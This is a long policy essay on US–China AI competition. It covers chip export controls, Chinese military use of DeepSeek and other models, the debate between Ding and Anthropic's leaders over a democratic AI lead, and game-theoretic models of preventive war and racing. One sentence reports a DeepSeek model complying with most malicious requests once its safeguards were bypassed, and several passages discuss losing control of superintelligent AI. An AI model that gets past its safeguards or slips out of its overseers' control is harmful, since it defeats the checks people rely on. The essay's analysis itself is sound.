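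Universities with military ties have also bought restricted chips. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) draws on 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 that Reuters reviewed. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does missile and aircraft research, paid 874,700 yuan for two H200s in October. The chips were for its management school, so the purchase is weak evidence of a weapons program. Its cybersecurity school had rented servers with eight H200s each from Chinese suppliers, at about 441,000 yuan per server for seven months. Renting eight chips for that period cost about as much as buying one, and it required no shipment that customs officers could stop.

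C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) found at least 56 restricted chips in university and institute contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, worth $1.7 million. This is a tiny number of chips compared with the hundreds of thousands smugglers may have brought into China, which suggests that the Chinese military gains more from the models companies train than from the chips it buys itself.

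### Chinese models in Chinese uniforms

China's military quickly began asking for these models. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and by March a military unit in Anhui Province wanted to use DeepSeek in a cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks and defense. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 that named DeepSeek, a small share of the notices on a platform that posts around 25,000 a day.

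Later requests also name other companies' models. A May 2026 notice called for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models on a military network with no internet connection, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarizes a congressional investigation. The investigators also cite a cyber range notice dated July 10 that uses the same two phrases as the Anhui notice, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration," so the two may belong to one project. The investigators did not identify a live operation in which the military used DeepSeek.

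Some military researchers also train their own models on the outputs of American ones. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that report doing this with OpenAI and Anthropic models. The papers show only that researchers tried the method, and the patents may describe systems nobody has built.

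Some Chinese military experts have reservations about DeepSeek's models. Researchers at an army academy judged R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and found that another DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Others worried about leaks and about tests with too few samples. But suppliers already run DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips for military customers, so denying the army American chips would not stop it from using the models.

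McFaul and Bresnick conclude instead that slowing China's civilian labs also slows its military, because the military adopts the labs' models and many of the labs train on American chips. This is the strongest argument for export controls from the procurement evidence. If it is right, the military is delayed by about as long as Chinese models lag, currently three to eight months, plus whatever stricter controls would add.

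### Ding's case for diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power from technologies like electricity and computing more by spreading them through the whole economy than by inventing them first. The benefits come only after many industries have redesigned their work around the technology, which can take decades. Ding thinks the countries that do this best train large numbers of competent engineers, through ordinary schools and shared technical standards as much as through elite laboratories.

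His evidence is historical. In the late 19th century, Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. In the 1980s, Japan did so well in consumer electronics and memory chips that many Americans believed it would overtake the United States. Computers then spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan fell back. Critics can object that he relies on few cases, and that the United States also had a bigger population and home market than either Germany or Japan.

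Ding's argument weakens the case for delaying a rival by a few months, but chips still matter because running AI throughout an economy every day takes a lot of compute. If he is right, chip controls do more by limiting how many copies of its models China can run than by holding back its best model. But *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, warns that restricting compute for training may not stop China from gaining an advantage by deploying AI across its industries.

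### Two speeds of military adoption

The American military's experience fits this theory about national productivity fairly well, although the theory need not hold for armies, which can order people to use a tool. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 as a narrow experiment in analyzing drone video (Pigman, 2026, *AI at war*). That was nine years before the Iran war. Every US combatant command now uses Maven, which has replaced between six and ten older systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Yet Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that fewer than half of the department's employees use AI.

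Adding a new model to a working system is much faster than building the system. Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 that they would offer Claude to US defense agencies, and Central Command was using it in a war about 16 months later. In January 2026 the Pentagon required its offices to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. That deadline is close to Anthropic's "weeks, not years," but it applies to replacing one model with another, after someone has spent years building the connections to sensors, data and weapons. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon then missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

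China's armed forces, the PLA, have a different obstacle. For *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) interviewed military personnel from six countries who had dealt with the PLA directly. They expect it to struggle in wartime with targets it hasn't planned for. Each unit's commander shares authority with a political commissar, and purges have removed many senior officers. Corruption has led to falsified training and maintenance records, which are also bad data for any AI system that relies on them.

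In October 2026 two writers complained in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, that troops in recent conflicts had missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level" before striking. Faster software can't fix this by itself. If it takes 20 minutes to find a target and 40 to get permission to fire, a model that finds the target in one minute shortens the whole process by about a third. Ukrainian troops using Delta can fire without asking again if their commander has already delegated the authority and the target is in their area. Chinese leaders may prefer to use AI to help senior officers control more units centrally, so that they don't have to trust junior officers.

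### When a new capability matters at once

Cyber operations are the best counterexample to the idea that militaries adopt AI slowly. A few hundred specialists can start using a better model on the day they get it, without retraining an army or building a factory. Their gains may also outlast their lead. If they break into a power company's network during a four-month lead, they may still have access a year later, when the rival has an equally good model. A method for breaking a widely used cipher would be even more valuable, because whoever had it could immediately start reading messages they had already intercepted.

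Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), working with the House committee on China, stress that such a head start may be short, citing the roughly five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. They also warn about attacks in South Korea, where hackers broke into several large banks and other financial institutions within days in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

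The South Korean case supports the idea that harm can be sudden, but not that it comes from having the most advanced models. DeepSeek's models were well behind the frontier, and the attackers did the damage with a capability that had already spread, against defenders who had not yet adapted. Hacking a bank is also much easier than disabling an air defense network exactly when aircraft need to pass it. Disabling the network takes months of intelligence work on that particular system, and the operators can't be sure the attack will work until they use it. A larger fear is that a sudden advance could make a disarming first strike look possible.

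### What a lead of a few months is worth

For most uses, the lead that matters in a war depends on adoption as well as on models:

lead in the field = lead in models + rival's adoption time − own adoption time

Suppose American models are seven months ahead and both armies take two years to put a new capability into service. The American lead in the field is then also seven months. Different adoption times change it considerably:

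| American adoption time | Chinese adoption time | American lead in the field |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 months | 7 months |
| 24 months | 18 months | 1 month |
| 24 months | 12 months | 5 months behind |
| 12 months | 24 months | 19 months |

Nobody has measured these times well enough to say which row is closest. The procurement records suggest that the Chinese military can order prototypes quickly, while *Peace Disease* suggests that it will have more trouble using them well in a war. Plausible differences in adoption time are as large as the gap in models. On the assumptions used earlier for the chip gap, doubling the American advantage in compute would add about four months to the lead. Cutting American adoption time from 24 months to 18 would add six, and the Pentagon can work on that without Dutch or Taiwanese cooperation.

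A lead of a few months is most useful in cyber operations, where adoption takes little time, and in systems like Maven that can already accept a new model. It is much less useful for drones and for anything that requires new training or a new chain of command. Kane and Chaudhry warn that when the Pentagon fields a model before anyone has worked out how it fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it, and the months saved on testing are lost.

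## The case for a lead held by democracies

People who want democracies to hold a long lead in AI are mostly thinking of systems far more capable than the ones armies use today. Their argument has five premises:

1. Very powerful AI is only a few years away.
2. It could give the country that holds it a decisive military advantage.
3. An authoritarian government would use it to repress its own people and coerce others.
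4. Export controls can preserve a lead long enough to matter.
5. Democracies would use the lead better, partly by giving up some of it for safety.

### From an "entente" to a number of months

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out one of the best-known versions of this case in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that the United States must reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, before China does. He says it should use part of its lead to make the technology safe, then offer its rivals a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference if they accept limits on the most dangerous technology.

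Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. In what he called an "entente", democracies would secure the chip supply chain, use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that joined them. Most of that essay is about what AI could do for medicine and prosperity, but he turned to the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He thinks denying China chips can slow it by a few years at most, because it will eventually make its own.

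In May 2026, Anthropic made this argument in a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States tightens its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the second, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster, and cheap Huawei and Alibaba data centers spread through poorer countries.

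The paper proposes three policies. The first is to stop smuggling, close off foreign data centers and tighten the rules on chipmaking machines. The second is to make clear in law that distillation attacks are illegal, and to help American labs share information about them. The third is to promote American AI abroad. The US government partly adopted the first with its November rule on remote access.

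Jeffrey Ding replied in his newsletter, ChinAI, with *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, which questions seven assumptions, including that only two futures are possible. He has a point, because a nine-month lead would fit neither scenario. The world also doesn't divide neatly into American and Chinese systems, since the American company Perplexity lets its subscribers use a model from Moonshot, a Chinese company.

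### How soon powerful AI might arrive

Amodei defines powerful AI as a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." In January 2026 he thought this might be one or two years away, partly because AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next model. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, spoke of five to ten years in a World Economic Forum discussion that month.

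Ding points out that Amodei predicted in January 2025 that such AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, whereas Anthropic's paper is about 2028. He compares the forecast to a basketball prospect who was always "two years away from being two years away." The comparison is a little unfair, because the forecast slipped by about a year over 16 months, so the predicted date did get slightly closer.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) takes up Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman's question of whether AI will accelerate toward superintelligence or level off. If it is about to accelerate, delaying China for a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage. If not, strict controls shut American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and hand their customers to Huawei. Brookings concluded in February 2026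 that progress had stalled, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed two months later that it had not.

It is still true that if controls can delay China by only a few years, they matter most if powerful AI arrives within those years. If it arrives in 2036, the delay may be over, and China may have a chip industry that foreign governments can no longer restrict. Ding makes the same point about timing.

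Amodei would refuse to sell China chips even on a longer timeline. He thinks China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, so selling it chips only helps it in the meantime. Huawei's experience supports restricting chipmaking machines and memory more than it supports restricting finished chips, because a ban on chip sales also removes Huawei's strongest competitor. A long timeline therefore weakens the case for banning chip sales more than the case for restricting machines.

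### Whether a lead could decide a war

Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a two-year lead would be worth 20 years, about the coalition's lead over Iraq. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei suggests that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

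But the coalition's advantage came from weapons it had already built and crews it had already trained. A superintelligent model would first produce designs, and an army can't use a new weapon until it has been built. Ding found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. He also says Anthropic's claim about fielding new capabilities within weeks rests on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where development cycles have become unusually short.

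Even organizations that are good at using AI have to reorganize around it. Ding describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work.

Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories, and the factories would build billions of drones. This also depends on robotics advancing as quickly as software. His argument is more convincing for hacking, which needs no factories.

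A decisive advantage would be hardest to gain over a rival with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably find and destroy a rival's arsenal, while Amodei says only that deterrence might fail. An attacker would need to be almost certain of success, because destroying 95 percent of a 600-warhead arsenal would still leave 30 warheads, enough to destroy many cities.

### What an authoritarian government could do with it

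Dictators depend on police officers and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. Amodei fears that AI could remove this limit on their power by reading everyone's communications, identifying critics and controlling armed drones. Aschenbrenner adds that a perfectly obedient robot army would end the risk of coups and revolts, so a dictatorship could become permanent. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications.

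However, mass surveillance doesn't require the best model. If each of China's 1.4 billion people produces 20,000 tokens of speech and text a day, an AI system would have to read about 324 million tokens a second to cover everyone. At 1,000 tokens a second per H100, the rate assumed earlier for Maven, that would take 324,000 chips, or about 12 percent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use. The real share could be smaller, because models read text faster than they write it. Chip controls could make this surveillance more expensive, but they couldn't prevent it. Amodei himself accepts that even if no country could overpower another, each could still repress its own people, so a democratic lead would mainly benefit people outside China.

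Ding doubts that China keeping pace in AI would lead to repression spreading around the world. He cites two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who see the same mistake in the old belief that the internet would make countries democratic. They think Chinese infrastructure is unlikely to make a government repressive if it isn't already. Still, it can help a government that already wants to repress its people, which is a large part of what worries Anthropic.

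Anthropic also warns that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first access and could have used it against American infrastructure. Ding concedes part of this, because Chinese law requires companies to report software flaws to the state. But the law is vague about who must report what, and Ding isn't convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders. The vagueness offers little reassurance, since the government could probably get a model from a Chinese company without that law.

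### Where the 12 to 24 months come from

Anthropic doesn't derive its figure of 12 to 24 months. It cites a low estimate of Huawei's output and a study that found stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Executives at Chinese labs have complained about the shortage of chips, and one called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge." This is good evidence that the controls hurt, but it doesn't show how many months of lead they provide.

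The simple model used earlier for the chip gap can fill in the missing step. If effective compute grows *G*-fold a year, a lead of *t* years requires an advantage of *G* to the power of *t*:

| Growth in effective compute per year | Advantage needed for 12 months | Advantage needed for 24 months | Lead from an 11-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 5-fold | 25-fold | 18 months |
| 7.5-fold | 7.5-fold | 56-fold | 14 months |
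| 15-fold | 15-fold | 225-fold | 11 months |

The lower end of Anthropic's range is plausible, but a 24-month lead would require much more than an 11-fold advantage. Even a 14-month lead may be optimistic, because the same model's estimate of today's gap is too high.

Anthropic argues that more chips also lead to better algorithms, which could lengthen the lead. In the middle row of the table, efficiency triples each year. At that rate, an 11-fold advantage would produce a 24-month lead if Chinese labs learned each new method about a year and a half late. For that delay, American labs would have to keep secrets much better than they do now.

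If AI speeds up research in both countries, an 11-fold advantage translates into a shorter lead in months, but each month brings more progress. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could then be decisive. If research speeds up mainly for the leader, the gap widens by itself.

Anthropic also fears that if Chinese models come close to American ones, China could pull ahead by adopting AI faster. Ding replies that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and that China's military is worse than America's at using civilian technology. If he is right, a small American lead in models would become a larger lead in practice, and there would be less need for controls.

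Ding's objection to Anthropic's complaints about distillation is weaker. He cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's warning that Anthropic's broad language could hurt American developers. He also doubts that Anthropic is the right company to complain, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it pirated books. Anthropic may be hypocritical to complain, but that doesn't change how much distillation narrows the gap.

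### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Amodei describes the lead as a buffer that democracies can use to build AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner imagines the leader pausing for six months at a critical moment, or moving a large share of its compute from making models stronger to making them controllable. After a six-month pause, a country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead, while one with a two-month lead would be four months behind. Evenly matched rivals therefore have little room to slow down unless each can be sure that the other will too.

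Anthropic adds that the Chinese labs trailing American ones are less careful about safety. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In American government tests, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

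Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead is safer. He quotes Stuart Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical study of teams racing to build AI. In the study, when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes things worse at low levels of capability but better at higher ones. That result concerns the number of teams rather than the size of the leader's advantage, so it is weak evidence against Amodei's claim. Ding has a better, practical objection that tighter chip controls could undermine the cooperation with China that safety may require.

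A leader also has to know how far ahead it is. Suppose the US government believed that China was eight months behind and arranged a six-month pause in US development. If the true gap were three months, the United States would finish the pause three months behind. The gap is harder to judge when labs don't release their best models, and Anthropic observes that Chinese labs now seem to be keeping theirs private. A cautious government would use only the part of its lead it was sure of, which at present is very little.

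Knowing the size of a lead is not enough if the leader is unwilling to use it to slow down for safety, as Anthropic's conduct shows. In 2023 the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped the commitment in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company kept its existing safeguards but will add some of the most demanding ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

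This supports the claim that close rivals won't slow down. But Anthropic's closest rivals are American, and keeping chips from China doesn't increase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI or Google. The same revision turned a standard for protecting models against theft by foreign governments into a recommendation for the whole industry. A successful theft would wipe out much of the lead at once, and Aschenbrenner already considered theft a serious danger in 2024.

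Amodei recognizes that competition at home is also a problem. At Davos he said that without chip sales to China the race would be "between me and Demis," and that he was very confident they could work it out. Hassabis would also welcome a slower pace but thought it would require coordination.

Amodei wants a common legal framework to coordinate AI companies. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes Amodei's June proposal for independent tests of the most powerful models. Under the proposal, the government could block or reverse a release if the testers found an unacceptable risk. Such a law could let a country use its lead to spend more time on safety, because companies would know that their domestic competitors faced the same delay.

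So far, the politics have mostly gone the other way. Lawfare describes how the G7, a group of leading democracies, moved in 2025 from discussing AI's risks to focusing almost entirely on its benefits. Amodei complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest rules because there is so much money to be made. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviews Aschenbrenner's forecasts and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

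The United States has been ahead of China throughout this period, and its companies have kept racing one another. A longer lead would give the companies more time, but without a law or an agreement among them, they would probably use it to compete. Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Mythos Preview, which is a partial counterexample, but it didn't pause work on the model's successors.

### Abuse by democratic governments and companies

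Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first and democratic governments second among the actors who might use AI to seize or entrench power, and he also includes AI companies. A handful of people might be able to order a drone army to attack their fellow citizens, an unlawful order that human soldiers may refuse. Existing law may not be enough to prevent abuse. The US government could probably record conversations in public places legally, and AI could infer each citizen's loyalties from them.

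Amodei would therefore arm democracies with AI but forbid uses that make them resemble their enemies. In June, he suggested having courts as well as commanders oversee autonomous weapons and banning the use of these weapons at home. He would also stop the government from buying citizens' data in bulk and give anyone facing government action the right to use AI as good as the government's.

Current Affairs considers Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic. It objects to strengthening the American military when the United States had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission. Amodei argues that democracies can't otherwise defend themselves, and that laws can limit the abuse. But American commanders used Claude to help choose targets in Iran before any of the proposed laws had passed.

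According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the Commerce Department issued its order against foreign users of Anthropic's models, including citizens of allied democracies, the day after Amodei's June essay. In practice, one government could decide who had access to the lead without giving its closest allies a say.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that the plan is against even America's own interests. His main reason is that nobody yet knows how to control AI that is smarter than people, so the winner of the race could lose control of it. Amodei would reply that this is why the leader needs time. The two disagree about whether a leader would stop before building something it couldn't control.

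### Who gains from each policy

Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and may also leave more chips for Anthropic. When supplies are short, every chip sold to China is one an American lab can't buy. Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it wants to sell chips in China.

Nvidia is also Anthropic's business partner and planned to invest up to $10 billion in the company, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic CEO criticises Nvidia and US administration at Davos* (2026). At Davos, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compared selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports. His public criticism of an investor and the White House suggests that he means it, though Anthropic could still profit if he wins the argument.

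Aschenbrenner had a financial interest too. When his essay appeared, he was raising money for an investment fund based on its thesis, according to Lawfare. Ding worries that Anthropic's paper drew little criticism because many of the experts who could assess it work for the company or hope to.

These interests are a good reason to prefer figures that outsiders have checked. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output agrees with the one Anthropic uses, but nobody has provided similar support for a lead of 24 months.

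## How isolation and racing could lead to war

A government that expects to be much weaker later may prefer to fight now, and two governments that only want to be safe can frighten each other into a war. Political scientists worked out both ideas long before armies used AI. Both are reasons to doubt that China would let the United States open a long lead without doing anything drastic, as people who argue for such a lead assume.

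### The security dilemma

Many steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its sea lanes open, but a fleet that strong could also threaten German trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British regarded it as a purely offensive weapon. Each side had reason to feel threatened whether or not the other planned to attack.

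How severe the dilemma is depends mostly on whether attack is easier than defense, and on whether states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Doubly dangerous, with arms races and pressure to strike first | A dilemma, but states can often be safe together |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

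Jervis illustrates this with nuclear missiles. The submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s could destroy cities, but they were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and couldn't find the other side's submarines, so one superpower could build more of them without giving the other a military reason to respond. Land-based missiles could also hit the enemy's missiles on the ground, so building more of them looked like preparation for a first strike.

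As with land-based missiles, it is hard to tell whether a country's AI is meant for attack. The same model can repair software flaws or exploit them, and the same data center can train a medical model or a targeting model. Whether AI favors attack is less clear. Rendall and colleagues describe a fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, and an argument that countermeasures could prevent this. Believing that the attacker has the advantage can be dangerous even if the belief is false. Before 1914, most European leaders expected a short war that the attacker would win, and they armed and mobilized accordingly.

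AI is also harder to count than ships or missiles. Analysts can measure a data center's cooling equipment from satellite images, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. But *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that it is much harder to tell from outside which algorithms run there and what the resulting models can do. Even open testing leaves room for disagreement, since the US government got very different results for DeepSeek V4 from two sets of tests.

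*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because war destroys things both sides value, there should always be a bargain that both prefer to fighting. They can fail to reach it if each has secret information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate. With AI, both governments could enter a crisis believing they would win, because one of them might not know that the other had already broken into its military networks.

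A first-strike advantage makes a peaceful bargain harder to find. Suppose a war between two equally strong states would do each of them damage worth a tenth of what they are fighting over. If each has an even chance of winning, both are better off with any division that gives each side between 40 and 60 percent than with war. Suppose that striking first raises a state's chance of winning to 60 percent. Each can then expect 50 percent from a surprise attack after subtracting the damage, so only an exactly equal split prevents war. With a larger first-strike advantage, no split does. Fearon doubts that this has often caused wars by itself, but he thinks it makes other disputes more dangerous. Cyber weapons could have this effect because they work best on a victim who isn't expecting them.

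### Why a declining state might attack

Preventive war can happen even when both governments know exactly how strong the other is. Fearon argues that it happens because the rising state can't make a believable promise. His model covers many periods, but a two-period version shows how it works.

Two states divide a prize worth 1 now and 4 later. One is in decline. Its chance of winning a war is 0.5 now but only 0.2 later, when its rival is stronger. War reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.1 whenever it happens, and the winner keeps everything from then on.

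value of war now = 0.5 × (1 + 4) − 0.1 = 2.4

highest value of peace = 1 + (0.2 × 4 − 0.1) = 1.7

The 1 in the second line is the whole current prize, the most that the rising state can give up to keep the peace. Later, the rising state will offer the declining state only 0.7, just enough to make fighting not worthwhile. The declining state therefore attacks now.

Both states would be better off splitting the prize equally forever, which would give each of them 2.5. The rising state may sincerely promise this, but nothing forces it to keep its word once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight now because it dislikes the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an invasion.

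If the declining state's later chance of winning is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the later offer rises to 1.5. Peace can then be worth 2.5 to that state, which is more than war, so the peace holds. A state can therefore accept some decline, as long as its later chance of winning stays above 0.375.

Greater losses from war deter it less than one might expect. If the loss is 0.5 instead of 0.1, fighting now is worth 2.0 to the declining state. But that state is also less willing to fight later, so its rival can offer it less, and peace is worth only 1.3. War stops being the better choice only when the loss reaches 1.5, almost a third of the whole prize.

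A nuclear war would be far worse than that. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a government might still risk a limited attack on a rival's data centers and chip plants, using cyber operations or conventional weapons. Suppose the attacker's loss in the example would be 20 from a nuclear war, four times the value of the prize, and 0.1 from a limited attack. The attack would still be worthwhile if the chance of escalation was below 7 percent. The figures are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. Nuclear weapons do less to deter leaders from starting a war when those leaders are more confident that they can keep it small.

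Preventive motives seem to have been common. Fearon cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who judged that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind preventive war and the other commitment problems that Fearon describes.

### What the promise of a lasting lead implies

Some supporters of an American lead in AI want the kind of shift in power that is most dangerous in Fearon's model. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner military dominance within a few years. If the declining state will later have no chance of winning a war, the most it can get from peace is everything in dispute now and nothing later. Katzke and Futerman point out that Dario Amodei wrote of achieving "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991," the year the Soviet Union collapsed. An official in Beijing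 could reasonably read this as a forecast that China will be permanently weaker.

Aschenbrenner would have the United States promise the losers noninterference. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise believable, such as by committing itself publicly or writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how its models behave. But a penalty for breaking the promise that seems large today might matter little to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. Leaders and their aims also change. American voters might not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it.

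Patell and Guest are more optimistic when the rival is uncertain. To expect the worst, China would have to believe that AI can give a country a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage against China. In the example, suppose the declining state thinks its chance of winning will either fall to 0.2 or stay at 0.5. Attacking now is the better choice only if it thinks the fall is more than about 42 percent likely. A government that was 70 percent sure of each of the three beliefs, and treated them as independent, would put the probability that all three are true at 34 percent and wait. At 80 percent for each, the probability would be 51 percent, and it would attack.

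A little reassurance could therefore be enough to prevent war, but alarming news could just as easily push a government into starting one. The present chip controls are probably not threatening enough to do that. They have left Chinese models three to eight months behind and limited how many copies China can run, which is a gradual disadvantage rather than a collapse. Supporters of the controls say they hope for results that would be more threatening than those achieved so far.

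Fearon mentions another remedy: the rising state could give away some of its new strength. For this reason, European powers that gained territory used to compensate their rivals. Sharing advanced AI would be a modern equivalent, but the state that shared it would give up part of its lead.

### When racing pays

Supporters of racing often picture the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from that picture and revise it twice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best humans in every field. The numbers show how good each outcome is for one of the two states:

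| Outcome | The case for racing | With the risks of a race added | With doubts that the winner dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 accounts for several possible catastrophes, including misaligned AI, misuse, preventive war and the loss of secure nuclear deterrents. This makes the race more tragic but doesn't change the best choice, since 1 is still better than 0.

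They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead might not bring dominance and the rival could steal the leader's model weights or sabotage its data centers. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is correct in the strict sense, but it doesn't help their case much. With these payoffs, a state that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races, so any doubt about the rival is still a reason to race. For their argument to work, racing alone would have to be worth less than 3.

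The danger of losing control of the AI can make racing alone worth less than mutual restraint, which is worth 3. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 if all goes well but carries a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe worth −*L*. Its expected value is then 3.4 − 0.15*L*, which is below 3 once *L* is greater than about 2.7. The best and worst ordinary outcomes differ by 4, so *L* would surely be greater than 2.7 for human extinction. The game then becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

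Trust is still essential, because a catastrophe caused by one country harms both. If the rival is going to race anyway and a second racer doesn't add to the danger, a state that joins in can expect 1.7 − 0.15*L*, where *L* is the harm from a catastrophe, and one that holds back can expect −0.15*L*. Joining is better by 1.7, however large *L* is. Holding back makes sense only if a second racer does add to the danger or if the rival can be persuaded to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival who is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to, and that racing makes others more likely to race.

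Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma for similar reasons. They address people who already believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. An AI that could defeat a nuclear superpower could also threaten the country that built it, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power over their fellow citizens. The argument is much weaker against someone who wants an ordinary technological lead and doubts that superintelligence is coming. They accept that a country could seek such a lead without racing to superintelligence.

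*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) presents a more detailed model, in which two states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, while pausing carries none. A victory without catastrophe has a value of 1. The researchers then ask how bad a catastrophe must be for pausing to serve a state's own interests.

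The formulas give two thresholds for equal states in a contest where the loser gets nothing. If a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause. A state would pause while its rival races only if it judged that ratio to be above about 8.9. Between those thresholds, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

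The result depends partly on the 15 percent risk, which is the researchers' judgment, based on surveys in which many AI experts gave substantial odds to very bad outcomes. With a 5 percent risk, the thresholds become 2.9 and 5.2, so mutual restraint requires more fear of catastrophe but remains plausible. The model also overstates the benefits of pausing, because it assumes that one of the two states still gets superintelligence, at no risk to anyone. In reality, slow development would still be somewhat dangerous, and under a complete ban neither state would get superintelligence.

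The model may make cooperation look harder than it is, because each state chooses only once. If a government could detect cheating early and restart its own program, pausing would be less risky.

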